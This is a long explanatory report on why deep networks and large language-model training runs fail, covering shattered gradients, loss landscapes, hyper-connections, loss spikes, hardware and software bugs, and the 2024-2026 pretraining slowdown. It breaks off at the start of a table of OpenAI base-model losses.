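Even if the gradients had healthy sizes, something else about them could be wrong. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) examined whether gradients for different inputs resemble one another. Training averages the gradients over a batch of examples. If they are similar, the average is a useful direction to move the weights, but if they are unrelated, they mostly cancel out.

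Researchers built toy networks that turn one number into another and calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. The gradients of a 50-layer network with shortcuts still had visible structure.

A short calculation explains the difference. Before training, a typical input activates half of the rectifiers in each layer, and two typical inputs have a quarter of them in common. So half of the rectifiers that are active for one input are also active for the other. Signals travel only through active rectifiers, which means that the share of routes the two inputs have in common halves at every layer. After L layers, the correlation between their gradients is

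1/2^L,

which is below 0.001 after ten layers. With shortcuts and batch normalisation, the correlation in a sufficiently deep network is about

1/(β√L),

where β is a number by which the designer multiplies F(x). The smaller β is, the deeper the network has to be before this approximation holds. For 100 layers, the full model predicts a correlation of 0.1 if β is 1, and 0.7 if β is 0.1. Shortcuts without normalisation are much less effective, since the correlation then falls as (3/4)^L.

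In this calculation, the typical size of the plain network's gradient stays the same at every depth, while the correlation disappears. This would explain why He's team found nothing wrong when they measured gradient sizes.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested their explanation by changing only the starting weights. They paired each rectifier with a mirror image so that each pair, and therefore the whole network, was initially linear. The gradient of a linear network is the same for every input, so it can't shatter. Plain networks of up to 198 layers that started this way did about as well on CIFAR-10 as networks with shortcuts, while networks of the same design with ordinary starting weights got steadily worse with depth. This is good evidence that shattering causes much of the degradation. But the mathematics covers only networks before training, and they left open how shattering affects training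 itself.

### Rough loss surfaces

Training a network is like walking downhill in fog, where the weights are the walker's position and the loss is the height. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) mapped this terrain in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. Nobody can draw a surface with millions of dimensions, so they plotted how the loss changed as they moved a trained network's weights along two random directions.

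For 20-layer networks, the maps looked much the same with and without shortcuts. At 56 layers without shortcuts, the surface was so irregular that over large regions the downhill direction didn't point towards the minimum, and it was worse at 110 layers. With shortcuts, the 110-layer surface was about as smooth as the 20-layer one. The group couldn't train a 156-layer plain network at all, even with very small steps.

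A two-dimensional slice can miss bumps in other directions. Li and colleagues checked for this by calculating the strongest upward and downward curvature in the full space, and found that the smooth-looking regions were mostly as smooth as they appeared. A more serious limitation is that explaining the failure by a rough surface partly restates the problem, because it doesn't explain why depth makes the surface rough. Li and colleagues suggested a link to shattering, in which a very deep plain network starts in the rough region, where gradients carry no useful information.

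They also found that wider layers, with more neurons each, kept the surface smooth. This agrees with *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook that attributes degradation to too much depth for the network's width and suggests that shortcuts raise the best ratio of depth to width.

### Ten thousand layers without shortcuts

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, went much further with starting weights, training networks of 10,000 layers without shortcuts or batch normalisation. Their theory describes two regimes for a network with random weights. In one, different inputs become more alike from layer to layer and gradients vanish. In the other, similar inputs drift apart and gradients explode. On the boundary between the two, signals can pass through any number of layers.

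A network on the boundary preserves the signal's size on average, but some parts of the signal can still grow while others shrink. So the group used orthogonal starting weights, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a 4,000-layer network with ordinary random weights on the boundary was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 training steps, while one with orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000.

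A network can also train well but perform badly on new pictures. One version with 2,048 layers classified 100% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly and only about 70% of the test pictures. Xiao and colleagues found that very deep networks preserved only the parts of a picture's signal that were uniform across space. They corrected this by putting all the initial weight at the centre of each image filter, and test accuracy rose to 82%, even with 10,000 layers.

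This is far below the roughly 94% that He's team got with 110 layers and shortcuts. Much of the gap comes from the experiment's design, which shrank the pictures early to save computation and left out most of the usual training techniques. A 50-layer version without the early shrinking reached 89.9%. Still, test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that shortcuts probably make a network better as well as easier to train.

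These experiments suggest that researchers would probably have been able to train very deep networks by 2017 or 2018 even if nobody had thought of shortcuts, though with less accurate results. But part of that work was an attempt to explain why shortcuts succeeded, so without shortcuts it might have come later.

### How far the explanations agree

All the explanations treat degradation as a failure of training rather than a limit on what deep networks can represent. The strongest evidence for this comes from experiments showing that the same network can fail or succeed depending on its starting weights. Shattered gradients and rough surfaces are also compatible explanations, since gradients on a rough surface would be expected to change abruptly from place to place.

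Sources agree less about vanishing gradients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* still uses them to explain why plain networks get worse with depth, but its example uses sigmoids, while He's networks used rectifiers and batch normalisation. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) treats vanishing and shattering as two separate problems that shortcuts reduce. This seems right, although only shattering fits what He's team measured.

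*Demystifying ResNet* (2016) summarises another proposal, that a network with shortcuts is really a collection of shallow networks. The formula for two blocks has four terms, one for each route through them, and most routes through a long stack skip many layers. If so, shortcuts partly avoid the problem of training deep networks instead of solving it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) offers some support. In simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 1.5 times worse even with shortcuts, and 3.5 times worse without them.

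Nobody has shown how much each cause contributed to the original result. The 34-layer network without shortcuts was only slightly worse than the 18-layer one, whereas most later experiments used much deeper or simpler networks.

### Redesigned shortcuts in 2025 and 2026

With ordinary shortcuts, each block adds its output to a running total. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that this total grows with depth, so each new contribution counts for less. *Step by Step Network* (2025) describes a similar problem with the original input. In networks of more than 400 layers, the input becomes a negligible part of the total early in training, and optimisation becomes difficult again.

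One response is to replace the total with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, using weights that the network learns. The team behind the Kimi language models proposed this under the name Attention Residuals, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). *LayerRoPE* (2026) mentions a simpler option, which is to divide each block's input by a number that grows slowly with depth.

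Hyper-connections, a more ambitious redesign, replace the single running total with several parallel streams, usually four, which a learned matrix mixes at every layer. This improves language models but removes the guarantee that the input passes through unchanged. If the matrices amplify the signal by 14% at each layer, it grows by a factor of about 2,600 over 60 layers.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, observed this at the Chinese company DeepSeek while training a model with 27 billion parameters. The loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 steps, and they found that the mixing matrices together could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times. Such rises are a familiar problem in training language models, but here the engineers could identify a likely cause. To prevent the amplification, they required every matrix to have no negative entries and each row and column to add up to 1. Each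 new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't be larger than the largest of them, however many layers there are. The greatest amplification fell to about 1.6 times, and training took only 6.7% longer. The company's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models use this design.

It is still unclear why hyper-connections improve models. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different parts removed. Ordinary shortcuts gave a loss of 1.678, and DeepSeek's design, which constrains how the streams are mixed, gave 1.659. When they removed the mixing but let each layer learn which streams to read from and write to, the loss was 1.660. It was also 1.660 when they kept the reading and writing fixed and left the mixing unconstrained. Either part produces nearly the whole improvement without the other, and Zhang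 and colleagues describe the components as "insufficiently understood".

They also trained a 230-billion-parameter model at ten times the normal step size to see which designs would break. Gradients spiked to about 1.9 million in DeepSeek's version but stayed bounded in the versions without mixing. They therefore recommend leaving the streams unmixed and only adding each layer's output to them, which is He's 2015 formula applied to four streams instead of one.

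## Large training runs that failed without a visible cause

Developers train the largest language models on thousands of processors for weeks or months. These runs often go wrong, and the engineers often can't tell why. They usually restart from an earlier saved copy of the model. Researchers have since explained some of the failures, occasionally years later, but others remain unexplained. None of the published failures came close to stalling research for several years.

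### Broken machines in the OPT-175B run

In 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3, and published its engineers' logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a run on 992 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, the engineers paused training, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. They replaced more than 100 machines, and estimated from this that the system had also restarted itself at least 70 times.

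One broken GPU can stop a whole run because the processors work in lockstep. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes this problem in training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, where something broke almost every week. The team kept four spare machines ready and saved 360 checkpoints, so each restart lost little work.

Hardware failures in large runs are frequent but fairly predictable. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week while training the open model of that name, which is about the size of OPT-175B. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, gives the size of that run as 384 GPUs. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 16,000 should have between 6 and 12 a day. Meta's Llama 3 run used about that many and had 419 failures in 54 days, roughly 8 a day. The two counts may not cover exactly the same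 faults, but their agreement suggests that engineers can estimate the rate of hardware failures in advance and plan for it. Software recovered from 99% of the Llama 3 failures automatically.

The OPT team found it harder to deal with the loss, which sometimes began to rise and didn't come back down. The run used 16-bit numbers, which can't represent very small gradients. To avoid losing these gradients, the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor and reduced the factor whenever a result became too large to store. The team noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash to zero while the outputs of the model's last layer shot up.

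Zhang and colleagues therefore restarted from checkpoints at which the scaling factor was still healthy, and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Early in the run, they also reduced the limit on the size of the gradients from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler training algorithm, but it soon stopped making progress, so they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor rescued the run only some of the time. They had found fixes that worked without learning what caused the failures. The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on three.

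### The loss spikes in PaLM

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from the same year, had a similar problem. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) recalls that its loss spiked about 20 times, even though the team limited the size of the gradients throughout. Google's report on PaLM says the spikes came at irregular intervals, sometimes late in training. It also says the smaller versions of the model had none, so trial runs at those sizes gave no warning.

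To fix this, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The loss then passed the same point without spiking, so the skipped batches seemed to contain something harmful, such as corrupted text. To check, the team retrained on the batches from around a spike, starting from a different, earlier checkpoint.

| Starting checkpoint | Data | Result |
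|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the spike | Original batches | Spike |
| Shortly before the spike | Later batches | No spike |
| A different, earlier one | Original batches | No spike |

If the data alone had caused the spike, the third row should have shown one too. The team concluded that a spike needed a particular combination of data and weights. Some text may still raise the risk of a spike without being enough to cause one on its own. The OPT team left out parts of one text collection because those parts tended to make the gradients of a 1.3-billion-parameter model spike.

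Google's engineers did not find the cause of the problem in PaLM's training because experiments on the full-sized model were too expensive. Their workaround set training back only a few hundred steps each time, so they could finish the model without knowing the cause.

Spikes were not inevitable at this scale. BLOOM had only one and recovered quickly, according to its developers. Their account is a better source than Foreman, who lists BLOOM among the runs with frequent spikes.

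### Growing attention scores

Researchers found one cause of such instability in the attention mechanism, which a transformer uses to decide how much each token (a word or part of a word) should draw on the others. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the token it is processing and another called a key for each token it might draw on. The score for a pair of tokens is

score = (query · key) / √d,

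where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the length of the lists. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the shares are 73% and 27%. If both scores become ten times larger, the shares are 99.995% and 0.005%.

Training can push attention scores up quickly because it adjusts both the queries and the keys. If both double, the score quadruples. Once nearly all the attention goes to one token, small changes in the scores have almost no effect, so the gradient does little to correct the problem. A slightly larger change can suddenly move all the attention to a different token.

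In 2023 Google researchers found that the loss of large image transformers diverged after a few thousand training steps. They prevented this by rescaling the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them to get attention scores. The same year, a Google DeepMind team produced the same instability in small language models by raising the learning rate, and the same remedy worked. They also showed that researchers could predict an instability in a larger model by measuring how attention scores grew with size across smaller models.

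A later remedy, clipping, acts only when it is needed. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used it in 2025 to train Kimi K2. If the largest score S in one part of the attention mechanism exceeds 100, the software multiplies the weights that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by

√(100/S).

For S = 400, the factor is one half. Halving both the queries and the keys cuts the score to a quarter, from 400 to 100. Moonshot reported that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as PaLM, without any loss spikes. In 2026 the American company Arcee AI also reported no loss spikes for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens.

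The explanation took about a year to appear, and training runs without spikes took about three. Meanwhile, developers used workarounds to keep training larger and better models. The models trained without spikes differ from PaLM in many other ways, so their success does not prove that attention scores caused PaLM's 20 spikes.

Other instabilities remain. DeepSeek's engineers traced a sudden rise in loss to the matrices that mixed parallel streams between layers. At Argonne, Foreman and his colleagues tried to train an 80-billion-parameter model with several optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes in the weights. With three of them, the calculations broke down within 14 steps. The gradient became infinite while the loss still looked normal, and the loss became infinite one step later. Foreman attributes the failures to using a 16-bit number format for so wide a model, because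 failures with three optimizers suggest a shared cause. This is plausible, but one of the three failed through an overflow in a term that the others don't compute. The remedies he lists, a slower start and a limit on gradients, would also work against several other causes.

### The least popular explanation at OpenAI

OpenAI spent about two years on GPT-4.5, including a year of planning and several large trial runs before training began. In April 2025 it released a recording of team members discussing what had gone wrong. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary of the recording, quotes one of them saying a run is very unlikely to start without bugs, so the team expected problems but could not predict which ones.

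Some of the problems were rare crashes, about one in every hundred or thousand steps. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that crashes this rare were easy to dismiss, but that the team made a point of pursuing them. The team had several open problems at the time, and their symptoms seemed unrelated. The engineers voted on which hypothesis was most likely to be right, and the true cause "got the least votes".

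The fault in OpenAI's run was in a function that adds up a list of numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that much of the AI industry uses. According to a blog post by the company Timewell, the function read or wrote the wrong part of the computer's memory, but only for certain kinds of data and on a rarely used path through the code. The team had first suspected its own, more complicated GPU code. Then an engineer reading through the code noticed that OpenAI's run did take the rare path. Fixing the bug also solved the other open problems.

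The vote was a reasonable mistake, because new and complicated code usually has more bugs than a basic function that thousands of programmers use every day. But most of those programmers never ran the faulty part of the function, so their experience was not evidence that this part worked. The team had also assumed that different symptoms had different causes.

Before the run, the engineers expected bugs in general but had not identified this one as a possible obstacle. Once the crashes began, the bug was on their list of possible explanations. They gave it too low a probability, but they could still find it by working through the unlikely hypotheses as well as the likely ones.

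The problems slowed the run while they lasted. One speaker recalled that the estimated time to completion fell from about two years to something tangible as the team fixed problems and improved the system. OpenAI finished the run and released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a mixed reception.

### Two crashes that looked like one

A year later, a different OpenAI team made the opposite mistake while investigating crashes in Rockset, a service that lets ChatGPT search a user's files and past conversations. This was not a training run, but the engineers faced the same kind of puzzle, which *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes in detail.

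When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. In the Rockset crashes, a function appeared to finish normally and then return to an address that contained no code. In some crashes the stored address was blank, and in others the processor's record of where to find it was off by eight bytes. The engineers assumed that both kinds of crash had the same cause, and found strong evidence against every explanation they could think of. They ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine, and error-handling code because some of the crashes occurred where no such code was running.

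The engineers couldn't find the cause by studying a few crashes closely, so they had ChatGPT write a program to classify every crash from the previous year. The results immediately showed two separate groups. The eight-byte crashes all came from one region and had a clear starting date, and the engineers traced them to a single faulty machine. The crashes with blank addresses occurred in many places, always while the software that crashed was handling an error. Before the engineers separated the two groups, evidence from each had seemed to rule out the correct explanation for the other.

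The blank addresses came from an 18-year-old bug in GNU libunwind, a free library that restores a program's state after an error. For the duration of a single instruction, about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, the library left the data it needed unprotected. If a timer signal arrived in that instant, it could overwrite the data. Bronson estimated whether something so unlikely could explain more than a dozen crashes a day:

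1. A signal arrived about every 10⁻² seconds, so the chance that it hit the unprotected instant was 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸ for each error.
2. An overloaded machine could produce 10⁴ errors a second, which gives 10⁻⁴ crashes a second.
3. Such a machine would therefore crash about once every 10⁴ seconds, or a little under three hours.

The bug had gone unnoticed for 18 years because few programs handle as many errors and receive as many signals as Rockset did. The crashes began after Rockset's engineers changed the signal handler to use more memory. The machine's fault remains partly unexplained. Weeks of stress tests never reproduced the error, although the eight-byte crashes stopped once the team took the machine out of service.

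### Finding the first wrong number

In both OpenAI cases, the engineers had to guess at a cause from symptoms. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at the University of Michigan and ByteDance, that avoids much of this guessing. Its main example is a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs that triggered an alarm after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days repeating the run with different settings and made no progress.

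The cause was a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. It corrupted a few entries in a table of weights on one GPU when rare patterns of tokens occurred. The next step used those weights and spread the error to other GPUs. By the time the loss visibly diverged, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers, and nothing about the loss indicated which GPU the error had started on.

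OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run that should perform the same calculations. Both runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same data and random numbers. The program records a short fingerprint of the inputs and outputs of each main operation, such as an attention block, and reports the first operation at which the two runs differ by even one bit. In the ByteDance case, the two runs had identical losses up to step 3,080. At step 3,081 the losses, both about 4.5, differed by 0.00001, which is too small to see on a graph.

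ByteDance engineers used OpGuard to diagnose 20 bugs in eight months, including 11 that earlier attempts had failed to solve. The tool cut diagnosis time from days to minutes and also detected more than 21 cases in which hardware produced wrong results without reporting an error. This is good evidence that many failures stay unexplained only because engineers lack the right tool.

But OpGuard needs a reference run that works. It can detect when a computer isn't doing the calculation its programmers intended, but not when the intended calculation is a bad one. If PaLM's spikes came from growing attention scores, for example, two error-free copies of the run would match bit for bit and spike at the same step, so OpGuard would detect no fault.

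### Whether larger runs bring new kinds of failure

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, asked someone with pretraining experience why so many runs fail. The source, whom he does not name in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* (2026), expects new failures at each new scale, because even arithmetic errors can take so many forms. Patel compares the problem to ageing, which some people argue would be nearly solved by curing the five or so diseases that people die of in old age. If training runs also fail in about five ways, a laboratory that has dealt with all five can expect few further problems.

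The notes describe two kinds of mistake. The first is letting a model use information from later in the text. Many large models divide their work among sub-networks called experts. If each expert selects its own tokens during training, a later token can take an earlier token's place. How the earlier token is processed then depends on later words, which aren't available when the model generates text. Patel repeats a rumour that this is why Meta's Llama 4 was disappointing. He has also heard that Google's Gemini 2 Pro had a related problem, in which experts left some of their tokens unprocessed. He gives no evidence for either claim.

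The second kind of mistake is a bias, an error that always goes in the same direction and so accumulates over a long run, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. Patel's example, also hearsay, is that the first attempts to train GPT-4 went badly because the software added up numbers from different GPUs in a 16-bit format.

Whether or not this happened at OpenAI, the arithmetic is easy to check. A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only every second one from there to 4,096, and every fourth one from there to 8,192. Suppose a program starts at zero and adds 1 ten thousand times:

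1. Every total up to 2,048 is exact.
2. The next total should be 2,049, which the format can't represent. It lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2,048.
3. Each further addition gives 2,048 again.

The final total is 2,048, about a fifth of the correct answer. According to Patel's notes, the total stops at 1,024, about a tenth of the correct answer, but the format can represent 1,025, so the total would keep growing past that point.

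The order of the additions matters too. If the program adds the ones in 100 groups of 100 and then adds the group totals, the result is 9,936, less than 1% too low. Real gradients are not all equal, so the error in a training run would be less regular.

This example supports Patel's source. A test with 1,000 ones gives the right answer, so a small trial run would not reveal the bug. The usual fix is to keep the total in a 32-bit format, which has 24 significant binary digits, but the same error then occurs at 16,777,216, about 8,000 times the original limit. The libunwind bug also appeared only after a rate passed a certain level.

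Most of the documented failures between 2022 and 2026 were of familiar kinds: failed machines, rounding errors, race conditions and unstable optimisation. The individual faults were new to the engineers who met them, but the broad kinds matter more for planning because checkpoints and bitwise comparison work against many faults that nobody has seen before. Neither Patel nor his source estimates how likely a wholly new kind of failure is.

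Engineers can automate recovery from a failure they don't understand. In May 2026, a training run at Argonne stopped producing output after 37 steps, with no error message. After half an hour, a monitoring program ended the run, replaced one machine without any evidence that it was at fault, and restarted the run. The second attempt reached step 296 before the team's time on the computer ran out.

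Foreman distinguishes such transient faults from systemic ones, which recur at every attempt. Only a systemic fault that affected the designs of all the leading laboratories could stall AGI research. The public record is a poor guide to how common systemic faults are, since companies mostly describe the runs they finished.

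## The slowdown in pretraining that was expected to last, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, the leading laboratories all seemed to have hit the same lasting obstacle. Journalists reported that larger models were barely better than their predecessors, and a co-founder of OpenAI said that pretraining as people knew it would end. Outsiders could only guess at the cause. AI progress sped up anyway because developers had found a better use for their computing power, and in 2026 pretraining itself began to improve much faster.

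### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws predict a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate this loss. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 1.39 if it was 25%. The loss on a test text, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all its tokens.

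The best-known scaling law comes from researchers at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models to find it and published it in 2022. For a model with N weights that trains on D tokens, they estimated:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 term would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

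The computing power a training run needs is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times as much computing power lets a developer make both N and D about 3.2 times larger. This lowers the loss to 1.86, and another tenfold increase lowers it only to 1.81. If the developer can't find more than 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss will stay above 1.85 however large the model is.

No comparable formula predicts what a model can do at a given loss. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. On a task with one step, hardly anyone would notice the difference. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in a November 2026 post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which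 loss. A training run can therefore reach the predicted loss and still produce a model that disappoints its users.

### The reports of 2024 and 2025

The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought it wasn't reliably better at tasks such as coding. The article suggested a shortage of good training text as one reason, but outsiders couldn't check this. Orion later became GPT-4.5.

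Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left it earlier in 2024, blamed the same shortage in a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December. In *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, a conversation published by Lee, his co-host Dean Ball summarised the talk as saying that pretraining was ending because companies had run out of internet data. Lambert, who trains models at the Allen Institute for AI, objected that Sutskever had only meant pretraining "as we know it", which grew quickly by taking ever more text from the internet. This narrower claim is compatible with later progress from new methods or other kinds of data. Sutskever also spoke in general terms and did not diagnose any particular model.

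GPT-4.5 had a cool reception. OpenAI charged 15 times as much as for GPT-4o to read a token and ten times as much to write one, and many users saw too little improvement to justify the price. The causes were unclear at the time, but later measurements explain much of the disappointment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the first scaling laws for language models, compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a scale that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures:

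| Model | Released | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

The extra pretraining made GPT-4.5 better at predicting text, giving it the lowest loss of the four models. It also scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. But users could already buy o1, which scored higher still, even though its base model predicted text no better than GPT-4o's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

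Meta's trouble is harder to explain. In April 2025 it previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, and the next month the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta did not announce a cause. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Behemoth used more than three times as much computing power as GPT-4 without clearly beating its rivals' best models. The unsupported rumour that Patel repeated was also about the Llama 4 models.

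*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites a broader claim by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. The claim, which gw calls common knowledge, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before March 2026. This may mean that no larger base model came into general use, since OpenAI did finish at least one large run, GPT-4.5. The losses OpenAI published in 2026 fit this weaker claim, but they don't show whether the company tried and failed or decided to use its computing power elsewhere.

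### Explanations for the slowdown

The most serious possibility was that pretraining had reached its limit, and larger models would hardly improve no matter how much anyone spent on them. In OpenAI's recorded discussion of GPT-4.5, one team member rejected this idea. They expected a series of gains in how efficiently models learn from data, 10% here and 20% there, and thought it "a little foolish" to predict walls "that we have no reason to predict". The forecast was right about the following 18 months, but the reasoning is weak. Researchers have no agreed theory of why scaling laws hold, so engineers could have approached a wall without any reason to predict it.

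One speaker in the same discussion gave some support to the idea of a data shortage, saying that computing power had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 on, the supply of some kinds of data mattered much more. By the DeepMind formula, though, the pattern people complained about, in which each larger model costs far more and improves only slightly, would appear with or without a data shortage, because even with plenty of data each tenfold increase brings a smaller gain.

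OpenAI had engineering trouble while training GPT-4.5, including the software bug that it eventually found. It also had to spread the run over several computer clusters because no single cluster was large enough. OpenAI's Amin Tootoonchian said that the old software could barely have kept up, and that another tenfold increase would require systems that tolerate faults better. These problems explain why a larger run would take time to prepare, but not why a finished model seemed unimpressive.

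Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, argued that pretraining slowed because developers had found a better investment. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for later stages, known as post-training. New techniques then made tripling the computing power for post-training at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million, not counting the cost of the research needed to develop them.

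This would explain why GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less computing power than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that this would have taken too many experiments and too much time while competitors were releasing better products. Epoch also expected the drop in computing power to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training could grow tenfold every four months, so if it began at 1% of the size of pretraining, it would catch up in eight months. After that, further growth would be as expensive as growth in pretraining. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more computing power than GPT-4.5.

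Several of these explanations could be true at once. A shift to reinforcement learning has the best support, because it explains why products improved even though their base models had the same loss, and it led to a prediction that larger runs would return. A strict limit on pretraining itself has the least support, because it should have affected every laboratory, and pretraining later improved rapidly. It is unclear whether a data shortage slowed pretraining, because companies rarely disclose what text they use or how much they have.

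### Reasoning models and Epoch's tests

The models that overtook GPT-4.5 were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, rewarding the steps that lead to correct answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion.

Epoch tracks AI progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models are rarely tested on the same ones. The method uses all the results together to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. It can then compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on. The scale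 is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On this index, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, the highest of any model without reasoning when it appeared, but o1 had scored 142.7 ten weeks earlier. By June 2026 the highest score was 162.5. Growth of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score of 136.6 gives about 167 for November 2026. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, roughly half a year ahead of that trend.

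A rising score doesn't prove that progress has accelerated, because a straight line and a curve can both pass close to a few noisy points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of trend to the early data, used each to predict the next six months of results, and repeated this as it added later models. On three measures, the best predictions came from using one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. These three measures were the Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

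The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers had not trained them for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning therefore works best. The tests don't show whether AI also improved faster at work that is hard to grade.

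Data on AI's performance in practical work are scarcer than benchmark data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's time horizons implied. This is a reason not to treat benchmark figures as a measure of usefulness, though four months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

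The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 for the Capabilities Index, several months before the first reasoning model, and in October 2024 for METR's time horizon. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter with experience fitting two lines to a trend warns that changing a few data points can easily move the point where the lines meet by months. nostalgebraist (2024) adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, that companies sped up at different times. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the date in the industry-wide data mostly reflects when the leading company changed its method.

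### The losses OpenAI published

Reinforcement learning could have produced all these gains, so they would not show that pretraining had recovered. OpenAI provided evidence of a recovery in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. It measured the loss on part of its own source code, which it could keep out of the training data.

| Model or group | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
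|---|---|---|
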